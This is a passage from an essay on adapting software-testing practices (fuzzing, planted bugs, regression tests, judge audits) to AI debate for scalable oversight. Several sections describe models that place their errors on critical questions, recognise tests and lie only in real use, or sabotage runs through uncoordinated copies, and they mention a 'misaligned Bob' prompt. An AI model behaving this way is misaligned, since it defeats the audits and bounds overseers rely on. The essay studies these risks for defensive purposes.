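The discovery probability is the chance that the next input does anything new, and the coverage rate is the average number of new things it does. The discovery probability is at least as large as the chance that the next input reveals a bug, since not everything new is a bug, and the coverage rate is at least as large as the discovery probability, since one input can do many new things.

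The Good–Turing estimate measures the last of the three and can be far too high. Lee and Böhme imagine a program with a rarely used branch about 1,000 blocks of code long. After 99 runs, the fuzzer has seen four blocks exactly once each, so the estimate is 0.04. The 100th run enters the long branch, which raises the number of blocks seen exactly once to 1,021 and the estimate to 10.21, impossible for a probability. Lee and Böhme instead count the runs that contain at least one block seen in no other run. That count rises only from two to three, so the estimate is 0.03.

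On eight real programs, the median error of their method was a fifth of Good–Turing's. A tester who waited for the Good–Turing estimate to fall below a chosen limit would have wasted seven times as much time before stopping as one who used their method.

Underestimating the remaining risk is more dangerous than overestimating it. The formulas assume that every input comes from the same distribution, but a fuzzer with coverage feedback changes its inputs according to what it finds, so its chance of reaching a particular bug rises over time. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz, 2021) found that standard estimators substantially understate the risk for such fuzzers, and developed new ones that allow for the changing behaviour. An engineer who stopped when the standard estimate looked low enough might have needed a campaign many times longer to reach that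 level of risk. A debater in self-play changes too, so an estimate based on its failure to find flaws early in training can understate the risk in the same way.

Even a correct estimate of new coverage can leave out a bug in code the fuzzer has already run, like the old flaw in FFmpeg. The chain of inequalities includes such a bug only if the bug itself counts as a new behaviour, and block coverage alone isn't enough to estimate how common unseen bugs are.

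### What more searching buys

As a fuzzer keeps running, it finds new code more and more slowly. Liyanage, Lee and colleagues, in *Extrapolating Coverage Rate in Greybox Fuzzing*, discuss stopping when the rate of discovery drops below a threshold, such as ten new branches every 15 minutes. Testers with a large budget might prefer to add machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the effect of adding machines, using data from almost 300 open-source programs and more than four years of processor time.

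One fuzzing study found that twice as many machines would find the same bugs in half the time. With 512 machines instead of one, the time needed to produce crashes in 166 fuzzing campaigns would fall from almost six hours to less than a minute. But each additional new bug multiplied the number of machines needed by a roughly constant factor, so that number grew exponentially.

A simple model explains the difference. In this model, a program has one bug that a random input triggers with a probability of one in a million, another at one in two million, a third at one in four million, and so on. A million inputs will probably trigger the first bug, and each doubling of the number of inputs brings roughly one more within reach, while also making every known bug easier to find again. Real programs don't follow this pattern exactly, and for some of them the returns were even worse.

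Böhme and Falk imagine that Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, switches to 2.5 million for a month, and finds and fixes five new critical bugs. By their rule, an attacker with the same fuzzer would need 250 million machines to find another five in a month. This is good news for defenders, because the bugs they missed are hard for others to find.

The figures come from rescaling the recorded times of smaller experiments, on the assumption that extra machines would share their discoveries instantly. Real machines lose some time to coordination, so finding new bugs should take more computing than the figures suggest. The rule also applies only to someone using the same kind of search. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) states this condition for residual risk in general: the estimate covers an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. AI agents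 have found flaws in code after 72 hours of fuzzing, which suggests that an agent that reads the code can find bugs that would take a fuzzer years to find.

For debate, the equivalent condition is that whoever later looks for flaws in Alice's answers is no better at finding them than Bob was. A million debates in which Bob found no flaw are little evidence about whether a stronger model, or Alice herself, knows of one.

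### When a model chooses where it fails

All these estimates assume that failures occur at random. In software, an attacker can violate this assumption, because a bug that affects one random input in a billion will occur every time for someone who has found the right input. But the attacker has to find the bug first, without help from the program. A capable AI model could violate the assumption itself by choosing which questions to answer falsely.

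In its May 2025 research agenda, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) expects that solving the obfuscated arguments problem would lead to theorems that guarantee correct answers in all but a small fraction ε of cases. Standard learning theory treats the remaining failures as random draws from the same distribution as the questions. AISI argues that this is a problem for debate theory because the worst case for safety is a model that can control where the failures fall.

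Suppose a model answers a million test questions without an error, which bounds its error rate at three per million. Over the next ten million questions, it could still give up to 30 wrong answers. Suppose also that 1,000 of those questions are critical, for instance because they ask whether a safety test is sound. If 30 errors fell at random, the chance that any of them landed on a critical question would be about 0.3 percent. A model that chose its errors could get 30 critical questions wrong. The bound would still hold, because it limits the number of wrong answers regardless of how much each one matters.

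A model that can recognise a test can avoid detection even more easily, by answering every test question correctly and giving false answers only in real use. The 3/n bound then doesn't limit how often it answers falsely in real use, because the test questions no longer represent the real ones.

Buhl and colleagues respond by assuming the worst about every error. Their argument applies only to settings where a few bad actions can't cause a disaster. A company would estimate how many bad actions an agent needs to sabotage a piece of research, and show that the agent is very unlikely to take that many in one run. Each run lasts a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours, before the company resets the data centre.

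If a run consists of 10,000 actions and the error rate is 0.1 percent, the expected number of bad actions is ten. If sabotage takes 30 bad actions and errors are independent, the chance of sabotage in one run is about one in four million. But an agent with the same average error rate could sabotage one run in three by committing 30 bad actions in that run and none in the other two. Copies of the agent could do this without communicating if each decided at random, with a one-in-three chance, whether to sabotage its run. Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without any contact. Resetting the data centre removes some opportunities for coordination, but the safety argument also needs a limit on the errors within each run.

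The same issue affects the human judgements a debate relies on. Suppose the majority of 1,000 judgements determines an answer, the count is 515 for yes and 485 for no, and 20 of the judgements may be wrong. Random errors would almost never reverse the result, because mistakes on the two sides mostly cancel. But if a liar can steer the debate so that all 20 errors are yes votes that should have been no, the correct count is 495 to 505 and the answer is wrong. UK AISI wants protocols that withstand systematic human errors. One idea from its team is to have the protocol check whether errors in the worst places could reverse the answer and, if so, report the result as uncertain. It would withhold an answer at 515 to 485 but could give one at 700 to 300.

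The agenda also proposes ways to reduce a model's control over its outputs. Users could average over many answers so that no single answer decides the outcome. For open-ended tasks such as writing code, researchers could look for a way to make the model choose at random among the acceptable solutions, so that it can't pick one for its hidden weakness. The agenda calls this "unexploitable search" and lists it as an open problem.

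### What random audits could restore

Random audits could recover part of what the ordinary bounds give. After the model has given its real answers, an auditor picks some at random and checks them much more thoroughly than usual. The model can't limit its false answers to unaudited questions, because the auditor chooses only after it has answered. The audited answers are also a fair sample of real use, so the 3/n bound applies again. If an auditor checks 3,000 of 300,000 answers and finds them all correct, the error rate is below 0.1 percent with 95 percent confidence, however the model placed its errors.

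That still allows about 300 wrong answers, and the model can put them where they do the most harm. Auditing 1 percent of answers gives a 95 percent chance of catching at least one of 300 lies, but only a 1 percent chance of catching a single lie. An auditor can improve the odds by checking every answer that looks critical and sampling the rest, but only if the auditor can identify the critical answers as well as the model can and checks them before anyone acts on them.

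Audits can change what a model learns. If a successful lie earns one point and auditors check 1 percent of answers, a penalty of more than 99 points makes lying lose points on average. But this works only for lies the auditor can recognise. Debate exists because people can't check some answers directly, so the audit has to be stronger than an ordinary debate, such as a review by a team of experts over several weeks or a complete check of every step. For an obfuscated argument with 1,000 steps, the auditor may have to examine nearly all of them, which is feasible for a few answers even when it would be far too much work for every debate in training.

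## Testing practices that can be used in debate

Besides running fuzzers, software testers measure how well their tools find bugs, combine different tools, keep old failures and test the tools themselves. Six such practices have a plausible counterpart in debate, but each depends on conditions that arguments may not meet.

### Planting known flaws

A fuzzer that finds nothing may be bad at finding bugs, so testers sometimes plant bugs and count how many it finds. LAVA, the tool behind the LAVA-M programs, automates the planting. It runs a program on an ordinary file, looks for bytes that hardly affect what the program does, and adds code that corrupts the program's memory when those bytes have a particular value (Bundt, Fasano and colleagues, 2022, *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*). Mutation testing uses the same idea to measure a set of tests. A tool makes small changes to a program, such as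 replacing "less than" with "at most", and counts how many make a test fail.

In debate, a researcher could plant flaws in sound arguments and count how many Bob finds. The count is a good indication of how well Bob finds other flaws only if those flaws are about as hard to find as the planted ones.

This condition often fails even in software. *Evaluating Fuzz Testing* (2018) warned that the bugs in LAVA-M may not resemble real ones, and that fairly simple techniques could find them all. Bundt and colleagues later ran eight fuzzers on 20 programs with planted bugs, using 83.5 years of processor time. The fuzzers found most of the planted bugs, but none of at least 50 real bugs already reported in the same programs. The comparison was a little unfair, because most of the real bugs are hard to notice without a memory sanitizer, which the team had not switched on, and 17 of them required different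 command-line options. But the planted bugs were also easier to reach. In the three programs with known real bugs, 85 percent of the planted ones were at most one jump away from code that fuzzers typically reached within an hour.

OpenAI used planted bugs to train a critic in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024). The researchers asked contractors to insert subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, describe each bug as if they had caught it in a review, and check that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. Because the contractors knew where the bugs were, they could easily tell which critiques had caught them, and their ratings provided the reward for training. The resulting model, CriticGPT, caught more inserted bugs than paid human reviewers. A critic trained only on unmodified code did much worse.

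Planted flaws are therefore useful for training, but McAleese and colleagues warn that the inserted bugs differed a lot from the errors language models make naturally. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this difference matters. Wu, Kapur and colleagues trained three small models to detect and correct errors planted in multiplications and Sudoku puzzles. For multiplication, the planted errors included over 95 percent of the mistakes the models made on their own. Even so, a Gemma model that detected 83 percent of the planted multiplication errors detected only 20 percent of natural ones. On Sudoku, a Qwen model's detection rate fell from 94 percent for planted errors to 8 percent for natural ones. Larger models might do better.

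Researchers can also plant flaws in ordinary prose. *FLAWS* (2025) is a set of 713 cases in which a language model inserted an error that undermines a main claim of a scientific paper. GPT 5, the best of five models tested, identified 39.1 percent of the errors when it could name ten suspicious passages per paper. *AI-Assisted Moot Courts* (2026) put ten kinds of fallacy into lawyers' answers to test whether simulated judges would object. One kind was treating two events that happen together as cause and effect.

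### What a score of 75 percent means

Suppose a researcher plants 200 flaws in a set of arguments and Bob finds 150 of them, or 75 percent. With a sample of 200, chance could move this figure by about six points either way. Bob also finds 30 real flaws in the same arguments. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the arguments contained about 40 real flaws (30 ÷ 0.75), and Bob missed about ten.

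Suppose 160 of the planted flaws were plain errors, such as wrong dates, and 40 were hidden assumptions that show up only when someone compares distant parts of the argument. Bob found 144 of the plain errors (90 percent) and six of the hidden assumptions (15 percent). If all the real flaws are hidden assumptions, and Bob found 30 of them, there were about 200 in total (30 ÷ 0.15), and about 170 remain.

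An opponent who designs flaws will favour the kind that Bob misses. If Alice starts with the researcher's mix, Bob misses 16 plain errors for every 34 hidden assumptions, so hidden assumptions make up 68 percent of the flaws that win for her. If training shifts her next set of flaws to that mix, Bob finds only 39 percent of them. After another round he finds 19 percent, and the figure eventually approaches 15 percent, although the share he finds of each kind stays the same. In real training Alice would change more slowly, and Bob would learn too.

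The practice would be more useful for debate if the researcher reported a separate score for each kind of flaw, to show which kinds an opponent is likely to use. It would also help if a trained opponent planted some of the flaws. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) describes a similar method, a game in which a model learns to reach the right answer from partly corrupted reasoning. However, the game starts from questions that the model already solves reliably, whereas debate is meant for questions whose answers nobody can easily check.

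### Using unlike critics

Ensemble fuzzing runs several different fuzzers on one program and lets them share the inputs they find. In experiments by Bundt and colleagues, QSYM, a fuzzer that solves for inputs that satisfy a program's branch conditions, found the most bugs in 10 of 16 programs. Four other fuzzers each found the most bugs in at least one of the rest. One of them, Angora, did so in two programs but could not generate any new inputs for four others.

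The counterpart in debate is to use critics from different model families, which helps only if they miss different flaws. Two critics that each find 75 percent of flaws will together find 94 percent if their misses are independent, but only 75 percent if they miss the same ones. The little evidence available, such as the errors in formal specifications that both GPT-5.4 and Kimi missed, suggests that their misses overlap heavily.

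A check that doesn't share a model's error can help correct it. In *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026) trained a small model to misread "at most n" as "less than n". The model then wrote practice tasks and trained on its answers that matched an answer key. When the key came from running the model's own programs, it contained the misreading in all 431 relevant tasks that the researchers could check in one round. After three rounds, the model answered at most 3 percent of the relevant test questions correctly. When the key instead came from programs written by the original model, which did not have the misreading, correct answers rose to between 23 and 58 percent in four runs.

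The better key came from the same family of models, so a critic can be useful even if it comes from the same company as Alice. It does have to be right where Alice is wrong. Chauhan and colleagues had planted the misreading themselves, so they knew which model lacked it. A company that trains debaters would rarely know in advance which model lacks a misreading.

Extra critics also produce extra false alarms, which a debate judge often can't dismiss by rerunning a program. If each of five critics wrongly objects to 5 percent of correct answers, and their mistakes are independent, about 23 percent of correct answers will face at least one false objection. A copy of Alice may also know what she exaggerated, an advantage that an unrelated critic lacks. A sensible panel would therefore include both copies and outsiders.

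### Replaying old refutations

When testers find an input that exposes a bug, they usually keep it as a regression test and run it again after every change to the program. The permanent driver tests that Donaldson's team made are an example. Each came from a bug in a driver that had passed all the existing tests, so it also filled a gap in those tests.

A debate developer could keep a store of successful refutations in the same way. Each entry would contain a question, a false argument and the objection that defeated it. The developer could ask each new version of Alice the question to see whether she makes the argument again, and give each new version of Bob the argument to see whether he still finds the flaw. This would help with a problem Irving and colleagues foresaw, in which debaters forget how to expose lies once they have none to practise on.

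A store of past refutations is useful only if the refutations are sound and the developer can recognise the same failure when it returns. Both are easy to check with a program, because the developer can run it on the stored input and see whether it fails. In a debate, Bob may have won with a false objection, and replaying that debate would train new models on the judge's mistake. Alice may also repeat the old argument in different words, so someone has to decide whether it is the same one. If the stored debates get into the training data, a model can pass the test by remembering them.

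A model may also pass the old test but fail similar questions that it used to get right, as happened in the experiment by Chauhan and colleagues. For example, a model that treats "at most" as "less than" will answer that two numbers in the list 3, 5, 8, 9 are at most 8, when the right answer is three. It will still correctly answer that two are at most 7, because 7 is not in the list. As the model learned to answer the first kind of question, it got the second kind wrong more often, for example by counting the 8. After three rounds, its count was too high in 18 to 38 percent of its answers to the second kind.

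If the store contained only the question about 8, the results would show steady improvement. Each entry therefore needs reworded versions and some neighbouring questions that the old model answered correctly. There seems to be no published test of such a store in debate training, so the case for it rests mainly on experience with software.

### Requiring evidence for each claim

A program that reads past the end of a list may pick up a meaningless number and use it in later calculations. A memory sanitizer stops the program at the faulty read, where the cause is easy to see.

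In debate, a similar rule would require each factual claim to come with a source, a calculation or code that the judge can run. If Alice says that burglary fell by 20 percent after another country passed a law, she would have to provide the table of figures. A wrong number would then show up immediately, before she based further steps of her argument on it.

The rule works if the judge can check the evidence without trusting either debater, which is realistic for quotations, arithmetic and code. A simple text search would have exposed the quotations Bob fabricated in the experiment by Kenton and colleagues. Runnable code would have settled the dispute over n = 0 in the experiment by Elasky and colleagues.

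Some researchers already give debaters instructions of this kind. A prompt in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) lists the judge's top priorities as decisive tests, such as counterexamples, followed by verified quotations, and warns of a penalty for unsupported claims. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) gives debaters sources to use in their arguments, but tells them that the judge may have limited access to evidence. A judge who can't open a source Alice cites can't check whether it supports her claim.

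An argument can mislead even when every fact in it is genuine, as the slanted detective-story debates by Liu and colleagues showed. Alice's burglary table may likewise be accurate and still mislead, because burglary had been falling for years before the law. Bob still has to notice the earlier decline, but he is much more likely to do so with the table in front of him.

### Repairing the answer

In counterexample-guided synthesis, one tool proposes a program and another looks for an input on which it fails. Suppose the program should return the larger of two numbers, x and y. The proposer starts with "return x", and the checker finds that this fails for x = 1 and y = 2. The proposer then tries "return y", which fails for x = 3 and y = 1. Its next program has to work for both pairs, so it proposes "return x if x is larger, otherwise return y". The checker proves this correct for every pair,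 and the process ends. Donaldson notes, however, that a related method, which uses false alarms to add detail to a simplified model of a program, can keep adding detail without ever reaching a proof.

In debate, Alice would revise her answer after a successful objection. This works as it does in synthesis only if Bob's objection is correct, someone checks the whole revised answer for new mistakes, and Alice is willing to change her answer. Ordinary debate guarantees none of these, and it discourages Alice from changing her answer because she loses reward by conceding. Carro and colleagues explicitly forbade their debaters to concede.

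Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tested what happens when models don't have to defend their original answers. They paired models from different developers and collected 620 difficult multiple-choice questions on which the two models disagreed and one was right. In the debate version, each model had to defend its original answer for five turns. In the cooperative version, the models tried to find the exact point they disagreed on, and each could adopt the other's answer. On average, weak judges were right 62.1 percent of the time with the cooperative version and 49.2 percent with debate.

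This is a large gain, but always taking the answer of the better model in each pair would have been right 64.6 percent of the time, though a user may not know which model is better. The models also often switched from right answers to wrong ones. By the researchers' counts, GPT-4o gave up a right answer about 86 percent of the time and a wrong one about 87 percent of the time, so whether it switched had almost nothing to do with which answer was right. Kimi K2 did better, at 27 and 48 percent. Jiang and colleagues also assume that the models generally follow instructions and reason in good faith, and say that a dishonest model would be a problem for both methods.

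Training can teach a model to be more selective about which criticism it accepts. *Improving Rationality in the Reasoning Process of Language Models through Self-playing Game* (2025) trains a model to revise its answer when a helpful critic points out a real error, and to keep its answer when a misleading critic tries to talk it out of a correct one. But this training sorts critiques by whether they lead to correct answers, so it too needs questions with known answers. A model may also recognise its mistake and still fail to fix it. Wu and colleagues found that their models often said they had made an error and then repeated it.

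### Auditing the judge

Testers also test their own tools. Researchers used Csmith, a generator of random C programs, to find fifty bugs in Frama-C, a tool for analysing C programs. Frama-C in turn exposed bugs in Csmith, which had produced some invalid programs.

Such tests need cases with known answers, which testers can sometimes construct. Donaldson describes a way to test logic solvers that starts with two formulas known to have solutions, such as x > 1 and y < 0. The tester adds a new variable, z = x + y, and replaces some of the x's with z − y and some of the y's with z − x. The combined formula looks much more complicated but must still have a solution, so a solver that reports none is wrong.

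A debate developer can similarly audit a judge by running debates on questions with known answers. Elasky and colleagues recommend doing this before using debate to provide rewards. Wherever debate helped in their experiment, the critic was better than the unaided judge, and the judge checked what the critic said. The audit would test for both conditions. Testing whether the debating model was better at checking answers than producing them would not have shown where debate helped, because this was true in all five pairings, including the two where debate did not help.

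Audits can reveal weaknesses that the transcripts alone don't show. In the cooperative experiment by Jiang and colleagues, the two models agreed in 607 cases when GPT-4o-mini was the judge. The judge accepted the agreed answer in 605 of them, although more than a third of the agreed answers were wrong. Without an answer key, the judge and the two models could have appeared to be finding the truth reliably.

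An audit can predict how the judge will do in practice only if its questions resemble the real ones and its debaters are as good at misleading the judge as the real debaters. The resemblance is hard to guarantee because people can't check the answers to the hardest real questions. It is easier to make the debaters better at misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues wrote instructions for a "misaligned Bob" whose only goal is to make the judge reach the wrong verdict, by inventing errors in correct solutions and defending the errors in wrong ones. A model trained against the judge over thousands of debates may find better tricks than one following such instructions, so the developer should repeat the audit during training with the current debaters.

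Debates can also expose faults in the answer key. Elasky and colleagues used debate transcripts to find places where the instructions in BigCodeBench, a programming benchmark, did not match its tests, and produced a corrected version of the benchmark.

### Which practices carry over

The table sorts the six practices by how much they would have to change for use in debate.

| Result | Practice | Reason or change needed |
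|---|---|---|
| Carries over | Auditing the judge | Questions with known answers exist in many fields, and the developer can repeat the audit as the debaters improve |
| Carries over | Requiring evidence | A machine can check quotations, calculations and code, though not whether they support the conclusion |
| Needs a change | Planting known flaws | A trained opponent should design some of the flaws, and each kind needs its own score |
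| Needs a change | Using unlike critics | The critics must miss different flaws, and the judge needs a way to reject false objections |
| Needs a change | Replaying old refutations | Someone must confirm each refutation and add reworded and neighbouring questions |
| Does not carry over | Repairing the answer from a counterexample | The objection may be false, nothing checks the whole revised answer, and a debater who concedes loses |
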